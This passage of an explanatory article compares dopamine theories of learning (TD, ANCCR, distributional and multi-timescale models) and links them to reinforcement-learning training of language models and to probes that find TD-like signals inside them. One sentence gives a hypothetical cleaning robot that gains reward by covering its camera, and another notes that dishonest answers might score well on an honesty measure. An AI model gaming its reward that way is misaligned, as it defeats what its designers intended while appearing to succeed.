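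The same preprint makes a stronger case for retrospective learning. When a cue stops leading to a reward, animals stop responding to it, but they relearn within a few trials if the reward returns. ANCCR can explain this because, in the model, the animal revises P(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives, so a period without rewards leaves the old association intact. Erasing it would require giving the animal rewards without the cue.

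The researchers taught mice that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half the time. One group then heard A without sugar until they stopped licking in response to it. A second group also heard A without sugar, but in between they heard B, which still brought sugar half the time. Later, both groups heard both tones without sugar, and then each tone again led to sugar half the time. The first group relearned A within a few trials. The second took as long as it had to learn A originally, and 40% of its mice never relearned it.

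A rival explanation is that mice treat the period without sugar as a separate situation and store a separate memory for it. To test this, the researchers gave a third group five daily sessions of A without sugar, then sessions of only B, with sugar half the time. If the first five sessions had protected the memory of A, the later sugar should not have affected it. But these mice relearned A slowly and B quickly. In another experiment, the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds as the sugar arrived after B, and the memory of A survived.

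These results come from the laboratory that devised ANCCR, and another TD model may still fit them. But the rewards in the third group erased the memory of A more than two days after the mice had stopped responding to it. That is hard to explain with a theory in which each correction applies to the moments just before it.

### The time between rewards

ANCCR also makes the unusual prediction that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are rarer. In the model, an animal updates its backward association only when it gets a reward, but it tracks the overall rates of cues and rewards continuously. For both estimates to cover the same stretch of the past, each update to the association must be larger when rewards are less frequent. If rewards come a tenth as often, the animal should learn ten times as much from each one.

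Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this with mice that heard a short tone before getting sugar water. One group completed 50 trials a day, a minute apart, and another completed 6 a day, ten minutes apart. The first group took 94 trials on average to start licking in anticipation, and the second took 8.8. Both groups needed about the same total training time, so the extra trials did not speed up the first group's learning. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

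Mice that had six trials a day, a minute apart, learned no faster per trial than mice that had 50, so the excitement of getting fewer rewards a day probably doesn't explain the faster learning. The researchers also left out the sugar on half the trials while keeping the tones a minute apart. This doubled the time between rewards, and the mice needed only 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as when every trial was rewarded. The spacing of rewards therefore seems to matter more than the spacing of cues. But the rule fails at long intervals. With an hour between trials, it predicts learning within 1.3 trials, and the mice took 3.6.

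Multiplying the learning rate by the time between rewards makes TD approximate these results. This version fits the behaviour almost as well as ANCCR does, but it gets the final size of the dopamine response wrong, and the multiplication doesn't follow from TD itself.

The mice that got sugar on only half the trials provided another test. In the worked example of TD learning, a missing reward produces a negative error as soon as the waiting state has some value. Dips at the missing sugar should therefore appear at about the same time as bursts at the tone, or even earlier. In six mice, the bursts appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dips appeared only after about 107. ANCCR predicts such a delay because missing sugar means nothing to a mouse until it has firmly learned that the tone leads to sugar. Burke and colleagues acknowledge that a TD model could produce the same order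 if animals first learned that a reward was coming and only later learned when. But in such a model, the error would no longer move gradually back from the reward to the cue.

The time between trials also affects whether dopamine ramps up as an animal nears a reward. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, played mice an eight-second tone and gave them sugar a second after it ended. In some sessions the pitch changed steadily, so the mice could hear how soon the sugar would come. Dopamine ramped up only when the pitch changed and the gaps between trials were short, averaging 8 seconds rather than 55. Mice running along a virtual corridor also showed ramps only when the gaps were short.

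ANCCR explains this by assuming that the length of an animal's memory depends on how often events occur. When events are frequent, the animal's memory is short, and it gives the end of the tone more credit for the sugar than the beginning. Uchida's laboratory attributes ramps to learned value rising steeply near the goal, which gives no obvious reason for the gap between trials to matter. But the experiment doesn't rule out adapting TD to fit the result. ANCCR, too, doesn't easily explain why ramps fade as animals practise a maze, and Floeder and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation.

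### Objections from both sides

In The Transmitter, Uchida argues that ANCCR fails to explain two well-known results. One is from the teleport experiment, in which dopamine followed sudden changes in value. Jeong and colleagues reported in 2022 that ANCCR reproduced that study's findings, but Uchida's group examined the output of Jeong's code and found that it did not match the findings.

The other result is the size of the dopamine dip when a reward is missing. Suppose one cue gives a 90% chance of a reward of 1 and another gives a 10% chance. Ignoring discounting, the TD error at a missing reward is −0.9 after the first cue and −0.1 after the second. Real dopamine dips are also deeper after the more reliable cue. Uchida says ANCCR needs arbitrary and untested assumptions to produce this pattern.

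Uchida also doubts that looking back sets ANCCR apart. A TD learner looks back too, because it uses an error at the reward to correct its estimates for earlier states. On this view, the more important difference is that a TD learner stores how much reward to expect from each state, while ANCCR stores how often a cue came before a reward.

Namboodiri's main answer is that TD is too flexible to count as one theory. The original model predicts that dopamine ramps flatten with practice. Modellers have revised it to avoid this prediction, but Namboodiri argues that the revised models work quite differently from the TD models that explain other experiments, and knows of no single version that explains them all. Namboodiri also considers it impossible for an animal to keep timing the interval since every cue that might turn out to matter, as the original model requires.

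These criticisms are reasonable, but they don't explain the teleport results. The best evidence for TD remains that dopamine follows changes in value and that a circuit seems to do the subtraction. The best evidence for ANCCR is the effect of the time between rewards and the finding that rewards can erase old memories. Each theory needs extra assumptions to handle the other's strongest results. Support for prediction errors continues to appear. In *Dopamine and learning*, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) discuss a study that found dopamine drives learning through a prediction error. The study ruled out the alternative that dopamine simply changes how much an animal values the reward, but ANCCR doesn't propose that.

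### Dopamine as a learning rate

Dopamine might instead control how much an animal learns from an experience, while another signal determines whether a behaviour becomes more or less likely. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) proposed this in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* after watching nine untrained mice learn that a tone came before sweetened water. The water arrived whatever the mice did, but they learned to collect it faster, partly by licking in advance. The mice with the largest dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials ended up licking in advance the least and collecting the water most slowly. One would expect the opposite if a larger response meant a larger error to learn from.

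In their model, the mouse learns a policy directly, without first learning the value of each state. Its behaviour changes after each trial according to this rule:

change in behaviour = learning rate × performance error

The performance error is positive if the mouse collects the water faster than expected and negative if it is slower. Dopamine sets the learning rate, so it determines the size of the change but not its direction.

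To test this, the researchers used light to roughly double the dopamine response as the water arrived. They did this in one group of mice only on trials when the mouse was already licking, and in another group only when it was not. If dopamine were an error signal or a reward, extra dopamine after licking should make the mice lick more.

The learning-rate model predicts the opposite. A mouse that licks in advance is already performing near its best, so chance variation will mostly make it slower than expected, and its average performance error is negative. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of −0.2, the change is −0.02. Doubling the learning rate makes the change −0.04, which discourages licking further. If the light added 0.3 to the error instead, the error would be +0.1 and the mouse would lick more. A mouse that doesn't lick in advance has more room for improvement,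 so its average error is positive and extra dopamine should make it lick more.

Both predictions held. The five mice that received extra dopamine after licking came to lick less in advance than the six that received it when they had not been licking. The groups were small and performed only one task, but the result is hard to explain if dopamine is simply the prediction error.

The results depended heavily on the strength of the stimulation. When the researchers followed a flash of light with a dopamine response about 5.5 times the size of a natural reward response, the mice's dopamine neurons began responding to the flash. A response 1.4 times the natural size did not have this effect, even after five sessions of about 150 trials each. Very strong stimulation after licking also made mice lick more, reversing the earlier result.

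Coddington and colleagues say that such strong stimulation is common in their field. Some of the optogenetic evidence that dopamine acts as an error signal may therefore depend on unnaturally large amounts of dopamine. Campbell and colleagues did get a learned response with stimulation matched to a drop of water, but it was very small.

Paton suggests in The Transmitter that the learning-rate theory and the TD theory could each be right about different parts of the brain. Coddington and colleagues think one circuit might support both kinds of learning. They compare this to AlphaGo, the Go program, which had separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions.

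### What the dispute changes for AI

TD learning works in machines whichever side is right about the brain. Uchida cites its success in AI when defending it against the claim that ANCCR is the better learning algorithm, but that success is little evidence that animals use it. Namboodiri accepts that a computer may have no difficulty with the constant timekeeping that seems impossible for an animal. The learning-rate theory offers engineers little new advice, since Coddington and colleagues took the idea of an adaptive learning rate from machine learning.

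The dispute weakens the argument that, because the brain learns by TD and human motives grow out of this learning, an AI trained by TD will form its motives as people do. The first premise is now in doubt, and the rival theories disagree about things that matter for motives.

A designer might try to remove a machine's learned attraction to a cue by presenting the cue repeatedly without a reward. In a simple TD learner, the cue's value falls to zero. In a mouse, the attraction can return within a few trials once the reward comes back, unless the mouse has received the reward without the cue in the meantime. Mouse behavior is therefore a poor guide to what a simple TD learner will retain. A large neural network may behave like neither, so the designer would have to test it.

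We also can't use the number of rewards an animal needs to develop a lasting taste for something to estimate how many a machine would need. A TD learner with a fixed learning rate usually learns more from 50 rewards than from 6, but Burke's mice learned about as much in an hour with 6 rewards as with 50.

Like TD, the rival theories also don't explain where motivation originally comes from. ANCCR begins with events that already matter to the animal, and the policy-learning model assumes that the mouse is trying to collect water quickly. Either theory could change our understanding of how a mouse comes to care about a tone that precedes sugar without explaining why the mouse cares about sugar.

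## Many dopamine signals instead of one number

In the original TD theory, dopamine carries a single number to every part of the striatum. But in recordings, the same drop of water can make one dopamine neuron fire faster and its neighbour fire more slowly, and some dopamine neurons respond to movements rather than rewards. This variety may carry information that a single number would lose, although for years researchers attributed much of it to noise.

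Suppose one cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, while another always leads to a reward of 5. An ordinary TD learner gives both cues a value of 5, so it can't distinguish the gamble from the certain reward. *Distributional reinforcement learning* can tell them apart because it learns how likely each possible reward is.

### How a spread of predictions arises

A simple distributional learner makes many predictions of the same reward. It corrects each prediction, V, using a prediction error, as in TD learning, but multiplies positive errors by one weight, a, and negative errors by another, b. These weights differ from one prediction to the next.

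In the gamble, V rises by a(10 − V) when the reward comes and falls by bV when it doesn't. Each happens half the time, so V settles where the rises and falls cancel out:

½ × a(10 − V) = ½ × bV, which gives V = 10a/(a + b)

If a and b are equal, V settles at the average, 5. If a is three times b, it settles at 7.5, and if b is three times a, it settles at 2.5. When the reward is always 5, every prediction settles at 5 because no surprises remain. The spread of the predictions therefore reflects how uncertain the reward is.

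If the reward of 10 comes with probability p, the same reasoning gives V = 10pa/(pa + (1 − p)b):

| Weights | Certain reward of 5 | 10% chance of 10 | 50% chance of 10 | 90% chance of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic (b is three times a) | 5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Balanced (a equals b) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Optimistic (a is three times b) | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 |

"Optimistic" here means that the prediction lies above the average. It never exceeds the best reward on offer.

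### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in existing recordings of mouse dopamine neurons from Uchida's laboratory. In one task, six mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. For each of 40 neurons, the researchers estimated the *reversal point*, the drop size at which the neuron's firing would neither rise nor fall. If the neuron signals a prediction error, its reversal point is the reward it predicts.

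In ordinary TD learning, all the neurons should have the same reversal point. In the mice, some neurons reversed between the two smallest drops and others between the two largest. A drop of 5 microlitres raised the firing of 13 neurons and lowered the firing of 10. Reversal points estimated from half of the trials predicted those from the other half, so measurement noise can't explain the variation. Differences between mice can't explain it either, because 16 neurons from one animal showed the same mixture.

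In another task, five mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. As the table shows, an optimistic neuron should respond to the 50% odour almost as strongly as to the 90% one, while a pessimistic neuron should respond to it more as it does to the 10% odour. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic and 9 significantly pessimistic. About 3 neurons in total would be expected to reach significance by chance.

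The best evidence that unequal weights cause the differences is that neurons whose firing changed more steeply for good surprises than for bad ones also had higher reversal points, as the formula predicts. From these slopes and reversal points, Dabney and colleagues reconstructed a distribution of rewards that matched several peaks in the real one.

The samples were small, and the researchers recorded most of the neurons in different sessions, when the mice's expectations could have differed. The mice's licking gave no sign that such differences explained the results. Other researchers have since proposed different explanations of the same data, including some in which the brain has no code for reward probabilities. But *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar link between reversal points and unequal responses in primates, in neurons of the anterior cingulate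 cortex rather than dopamine neurons. These neurons also differed in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises.

### The spread in the striatum

If dopamine teaches a spread of predictions, the striatum is the obvious place to look for them. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Lowet, Zheng and colleagues trained mice with six odours. Two were followed by no water, two by 4 microlitres, and two by either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance. The fixed and variable rewards had the same average, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of both.

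The researchers recorded almost 14,000 neurons in the striatum of 12 mice. Activity was more similar between the two fixed odours than between a fixed and a variable odour. A classifier trained to tell one fixed odour from one variable odour also distinguished the other pair better than chance. Those smells were new to it, so it must have picked up something about the variability of the reward. This information was spread across the population, and the researchers did not find an unusual number of single neurons that tracked variability.

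In their model, the two main types of striatal neuron learn differently. D1 neurons learn more from positive errors and D2 neurons more from negative ones. With weights in a ratio of three to one, a D1 neuron's prediction for the variable odour would settle at 5 microlitres and a D2 neuron's at 3, while both would settle at 4 for the fixed odour. Compared with the fixed odour, the variable odour should therefore evoke activity less like that for "no water" in D1 neurons and more like it in D2 neurons. Lowet and colleagues found this pattern when they imaged the two types separately, in four mice each. Switching either type on or off with light also changed the mice's licking in ways that fitted the model.

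To test whether dopamine teaches these predictions, Lowet and colleagues killed dopamine neurons that supply part of the striatum on one side of the brain before training five mice. After training, the striatum on that side distinguished fixed from variable odours less well than the intact side did, but it distinguished water from no water equally well. The result supports the distributional model and is harder to explain with the older model, in which dopamine mainly teaches the average. The affected side may still have learned the average because some dopamine neurons survived, or the cortex may have passed the average across from the healthy side. Lowet and colleagues also raise the possibility that animals can learn the average without dopamine.

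### How much and how soon

A single value also combines the size of a reward with its delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away and a reward of 9 one step away are both worth 8.1. A learner that also makes predictions with a discount factor of 0.5 can tell them apart, because those predictions are 2.5 and 4.5. For a single reward t steps away, dividing the 0.9 prediction by the 0.5 prediction gives 1.8ᵗ whatever the reward's size, which is 3.24 for two steps and 1.8 for one. With many discount factors, a learner can estimate how much reward to expect at each future moment.

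*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) found such a range of discount factors in mice. Each of four odours signalled water after a different delay, from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while others' responses declined gradually as the delay grew. Among the 50 neurons analysed, the discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers could work out the delay from the neurons' responses to the odour, but not after shuffling which response belonged to which neuron. A model with a single discount factor did worse at every delay except the shortest.

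These differences might also help explain dopamine ramps. Suppose value rises from 0.4 to 0.5 in one step along a corridor. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 has an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.05, while one with a discount factor of 0.6 has an error of −0.1. The same approach to the water can therefore make one neuron fire faster and another more slowly. In a virtual corridor, 53 of 90 neurons ramped up and 32 ramped down. The example assumes that the neurons share one estimate of value, but Masset and colleagues got similar results from a model in which the neurons share only an expectation of when the reward will come. Neither model obviously explains why ramps disappear when trials are far apart.

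A neuron's discount factor seems to depend partly on the neuron itself, not just on the task. Across the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from each task had a correlation of 0.45. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that location also matters in rats, with dopamine reflecting rewards further into the future in the ventral striatum than in the dorsolateral striatum.

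A mixture of discount factors could also explain why people and animals seem more impatient over short delays than over long ones. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) showed that a group of learners with different discount factors can produce this behaviour. If we average the values from discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, a reward loses 30% of its value over the first step of delay but only about 10% of its remaining value over the eleventh.

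An animal may also need to know which meal sizes go with which delays, not just the range of each. For example, food in one place might come as either a small meal soon or a large meal late, and in another as either a large meal soon or a small meal late. If each outcome is equally likely, the two places have the same range of sizes and the same range of delays, but a starving animal should prefer the second.

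Sousa (2024) developed an algorithm that learns this joint distribution. Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, looked for a similar map in mice. The paper's supplement lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice, 29 of them from two animals. A map with two dimensions needs neurons that cover many combinations of size and delay, so researchers will need larger samples to show how complete the map is in any one brain.

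### Signals about actions and neutral events

Some dopamine signals don't seem to concern reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied the rear end of the striatum, called the tail. Their mice heard a cloud of tones and had to go left or right for water, depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. Mice without the dopamine neurons that supply the tail learned more slowly and never performed as well as other mice.

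The researchers propose that dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly that action was predicted. For example, if a mouse goes left and the prediction for "left" was 0.2, the error is 0.8. Once the prediction reaches 0.9, the error is only 0.1. Each error strengthens the link between the sound and the movement, whether or not the mouse gets water.

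Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when mice moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and this response shrank as they learned the task. It grew again when white noise replaced the familiar tones, although the movement was the same. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the response. When Greenstreet and colleagues used light to release dopamine in the tail as mice made a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to make that choice after similar sounds. The light did not bias the choice during the same trial, and mice did not seek out or avoid a place where they received it. The dopamine therefore seems to have strengthened a habit without acting as a reward.

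A system like this can't discover which action is right. In simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing left and right at random, because it was repeating its own random choices. Adding action prediction errors to an ordinary reward learner sped up learning once the reward learner had begun to favour the correct side. The results in mice fit this account, since silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum consistently affected their choices only once they were getting more than about 65% of trials right.

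There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers excluded eight mice in which the signal responded to reward, because they thought the fibres had probably missed the tail, and examined six of the brains to check. This weakens the evidence that the tail has no reward signal, though the effects of stimulation don't depend on it. Second, dopamine in the tail also responds to threats such as loud sounds and puffs of air, even in the same mice. Separate groups of neurons may carry the two signals, but the experiments did not establish this.

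Dopamine also responds to errors in predicting events that have no value to the animal. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was linked to reward. Dopamine in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting these cues, and later tracked errors in predicting reward. An animal could use such a signal to learn how its surroundings work before that knowledge is useful.

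If dopamine signals both movement and reward, the cells that receive it need a way to respond differently to each. Jang and colleagues (2026) propose that acetylcholine, another neuromodulator, separates dopamine's role in learning from its role in movement. In *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning*, rats learned three tasks while researchers measured both chemicals in the nucleus accumbens. At first, acetylcholine dipped after all cues alike. Dopamine then began to distinguish cues by the reward they predicted, and the acetylcholine dips did so later. This sequence fits a model in which dopamine carries the error and acetylcholine sets how much the animal learns from it. In Coddington and colleagues' account, by contrast, dopamine sets the learning rate.

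Dopamine and acetylcholine don't interact in the same way everywhere in the striatum. In *An anatomical hotspot for striatal dopamine-acetylcholine interactions during reward and movement*, Bouabid, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured both chemicals across the whole striatum in mice. One tended to rise as the other fell mainly in the front of the dorsolateral striatum, with dopamine changing first. These correlations are evidence that the two are coordinated there, but they don't show how either chemical affects learning.

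### What AI gains from a spread of predictions

Distributional reinforcement learning came from computer science, and Dabney helped develop it before looking for it in mice. On 57 Atari games, distributional learners outperformed comparable learners that predicted only the average. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, write that finding the algorithm in the brain "validates" it and gives them more confidence that AI research is on the right track. But the algorithm's success in games came first and would stand even if the dopamine evidence turned out to be wrong.

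Predicting a spread of rewards seems to help mainly by giving a neural network more to learn from. A network that predicts only the average makes the same prediction for two situations with the same average reward but different risks, while a distributional network has to tell them apart. This can improve its performance even if it always chooses the action with the highest average reward. Multiple discount factors can help too. In a simulated maze by Masset and colleagues, one junction required giving distant rewards more weight, and another required giving them less. The learner made the best choice 83% of the time with one discount factor and 94% with two.

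A spread of predictions can also change what a system chooses. Suppose a learner can take a certain 4 or a gamble with an equal chance of 0 and 10. It will take the gamble if it follows its average prediction of 5, but the certain 4 if it follows the pessimistic prediction of 2.5. Designers could use this to make a system more cautious, but they would have to decide how cautious it should be. This caution doesn't protect against a badly chosen reward. If a cleaning robot earns 10 every time it covers its camera, its optimistic and pessimistic predictions for doing so will all settle at 10, and designers won't be able to detect the problem from the spread.

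It may be more useful to predict a distribution for the reward itself. Engineers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's judgements to score answers. If half of the judges give an answer 10 and half give it 0, its average is 5, the same as for a bland answer that everybody rates at 5. A reward model that predicts the full distribution of scores would show this disagreement, so engineers could choose to avoid answers that many people strongly dislike. The mathematics resembles that of distributional value learning, but the distribution here is over people's opinions of what is good. The dopamine experiments concern a distribution over how much water will arrive, so they provide little evidence for or against this design.

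Another option is to keep different kinds of reward separate. *Reward Bases* describes a learner that stores a value for each kind and weights it by current need:

V = (need for food × food value) + (need for water × water value)

Suppose one path has a food value of 10 and another a water value of 6. An animal with a need of 0.1 for food and 1 for water values the food path at 1 and the water path at 6. If the two needs swap, the values become 10 and 0.6 without any new learning. Keeping separate values would help with the problem Schultz and colleagues raised, in which a thirsty animal approaches food because it has only one error signal. The evidence in animals is preliminary, but some dopamine neurons respond more to errors about one kind of reward than another. The stored values also depend on how the animal behaved when it learned them, so they can mislead it after a large change in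 its needs.

Similarly, an AI designer could give each answer one score for helpfulness and another for honesty. If the two are added with equal weight, an answer that scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty gets the same total as one that scores 5 for each. Keeping the scores separate lets the designer set a minimum for honesty and reject the first answer. This works only if the designer thought to measure honesty and dishonest answers can't easily score well on that measure.

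## Prediction-error signals in language models

AI companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and each action is the choice of the next *token*, a word or part of a word. On a maths problem, the reward often comes only at the end: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A solution can run to thousands of tokens, so the training program has to determine which ones made the answer right or wrong.

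The training program gives each token an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse things went than expected. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely in similar contexts and tokens with negative advantages less likely. In the temporal-difference (TD) account, dopamine adjusts the likelihood of an animal's actions in the same way. One common method of calculating advantages uses TD errors directly.

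### Advantages from a critic

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) has an actor-critic design. The critic is typically a second network about as large as the language model. At every token it estimates V, which here is roughly the chance that the answer will turn out right. PPO's advantage is a weighted sum of TD errors, as Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*:

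advantage = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

Here δ₁ is the error at the present token, δ₂ the error at the next one, and so on. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count.

Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps. The critic gives it a 0.5 chance of success after reading the question, 0.8 after a clever first step and 0.3 after a slip in the second. The third step produces a wrong answer, so the reward is 0. With γ at 1, the numbers are:

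| Step | Estimate before | Estimate or reward after | TD error | Advantage if λ = 0 | Advantage if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever idea | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Slip | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Wrong answer | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

With λ at 0, the clever idea earns credit even though the answer was wrong, but only because the critic's estimate rose after it. With λ at 1, the critic's later estimates cancel out, and each advantage is the final reward minus the estimate just before the step. Hou and colleagues use a λ very close to 1, about 0.9993 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The critic's estimates still carry a lot of weight over a long answer. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the actual result gets only about half of the weight at the first token.

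The errors in the table behave much as dopamine does in the TD account, rising at good news and dipping at bad news before any reward arrives. The critic's learning is less like TD, because in both studies it learns from the final result rather than from its own next estimate, so value doesn't pass back one step at a time.

### A group average in place of a critic

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) does not use a critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The standard version then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.433, which gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58.

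The average of 0.25 serves as a forecast of the reward, so +0.75 is a prediction error, although no network has learned to make the forecast. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Similarly, the rat in the blocking experiment learned nothing about the sound because it already expected the food.

GRPO resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule more than TD learning because it treats the whole answer as one event. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistake in a solution that ends up correct gets as much credit as the step that fixed it. The method has no counterpart to the dopamine burst's shift from the juice to the light that predicts it. GRPO also forecasts reward from several attempts at the same question. An animal can't return to the same starting point, so its forecast has to rely on memory.

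### What current training recipes use

Early systems for training language models on human feedback mostly used PPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory because it doesn't need a second network, called a critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO for the model described in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the success of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. DeepSeek still uses GRPO for its V4 models, first to train separate specialists, and then trains a single model to combine their skills.

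Researchers have started using critics again, partly because language models now work as agents on long tasks. Some attempts at a task take far longer than others, and GRPO can't learn from any of them until the slowest in the group finishes. With a critic, the program can learn from a single attempt as soon as it ends. Hou and colleagues developed a method of this kind, which was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. In a test on a smaller model, the method raised the share of real software bugs fixed from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved GRPO. They also tried replacing the critic with a running average of the last eight rewards for each question, which worked reasonably well but not as well as the critic.

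Neither approach is better in every setting. Wei and colleagues compared them in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few answers, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. In maths, GRPO matched the version of PPO that relied least on its critic at 256 answers per update, and overtook the version that relied on it most at 1,024. In long tasks at a computer terminal, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048, the largest number they tried. They argue that a critic makes each update less noisy but its errors push every update in the same wrong direction, and that using more answers averages out the noise but not those errors.

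A critic can also be much simpler than PPO's. *SPPO* (2026) describes a method that estimates only once per question how likely the model is to solve it. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic was enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model, and this combination had the best average score of those tested.

These recipes come from open models, and the companies with the strongest closed models publish less about how they train them. The public recipes show that language models can learn well from either moment-by-moment prediction errors or a single error per answer. Engineers can choose between the two based on cost and accuracy, regardless of what dopamine turns out to signal.

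### A prediction error that nobody built in

A language model may also compute prediction errors internally. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had Llama 3 70B play a simple text game. The model chose left or right twice in each round, and only the second choice earned points. After seven rounds of random choices, it played 23 rounds itself and often found the best pair of choices. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed, so the model learned from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt.

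The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into simpler features. One feature's activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors of a reinforcement learner fitted to the game. It jumped when the model received an unexpected reward or ended up somewhere unexpected. Switching the feature off made the model play worse and choose less like a TD learner. Switching off the feature least related to TD error did not make the model choose less like a TD learner.

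Demircan and colleagues found similar signals when the model was only predicting the next item in a sequence, without rewards. Costa and colleagues found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral cues. Llama had learned only to predict text, so a model can develop something like a TD error without being trained on rewards. However, the experiments used small, artificial tasks, and a correlation of 0.58 leaves much of the feature's activity unexplained.

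### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction-error signals in models as they reasoned through ordinary problems. Each "neuron" in their paper is one of the thousands of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer for each token.

To find *value neurons*, they trained a *probe*, a small separate network that reads the numbers in one layer and predicts whether the model's answer will be right. They trained it by TD learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then they cut off the inputs the probe weighted least and measured how well it predicted success from the question alone. It did about as well with less than 1% of the layer's neurons as with all of them. The result held for several models and for maths, science questions, coding and following instructions.

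To find *dopamine neurons*, Xu and colleagues measured how each paragraph of an answer changed the chance of success. They had the model finish each answer several times from the end of every paragraph. If 30% of the continuations succeeded before a paragraph and 80% succeeded after it, the TD error for that paragraph was about +0.5. They trained another probe to predict these errors, and again a small share of the neurons was enough. One neuron in the fifth layer peaked when the model reached a key step on a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dipped when the model made a mistake on a problem it had seemed likely to solve.

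The evidence for dopamine neurons is weaker than these examples suggest. The researchers trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. Even then, the correlation between its predictions and the measured errors averaged 0.28 across the layers of one model. It fell to 0.15 when the researchers included paragraphs with changes as small as 0.1.

### What happens without the value neurons

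A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether a 7-billion-parameter model uses its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in a single layer. In the second layer, this cut accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, from 75.2% to 37.0%. When they zeroed the same number of random neurons instead, accuracy was 77.0%. In the fifth layer, zeroing the value neurons cut accuracy to 1.2%.

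The researchers then compared reasoning with the recall of facts, using the second layer again:

| Test | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Maths reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Science reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the next token instead of success. Removing the neurons this probe relied on did no harm, so removing neurons that a probe relies on isn't enough to cause the damage.

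The paper describes these results as preliminary and names two confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might pick out different neurons. The value neurons might also overlap with neurons whose activity is unusually large, in which case removing the value neurons could disrupt the model regardless of what they represent. Removing several known kinds of unusual neuron did much less damage, which is evidence against the second explanation but doesn't rule it out. The paper thanks Nell Watson for an independent replication but doesn't give its results.

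The pattern has other possible explanations. A neuron that helps a model do maths is likely to help a probe predict whether the maths will come out right, even if the neuron doesn't represent value. Maths solutions are also much longer than answers to factual questions, so small disturbances at every token have more chance to add up. The experiment is good evidence that these neurons matter for reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they matter because they carry an estimate of reward.

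### Carrying an error and learning from it

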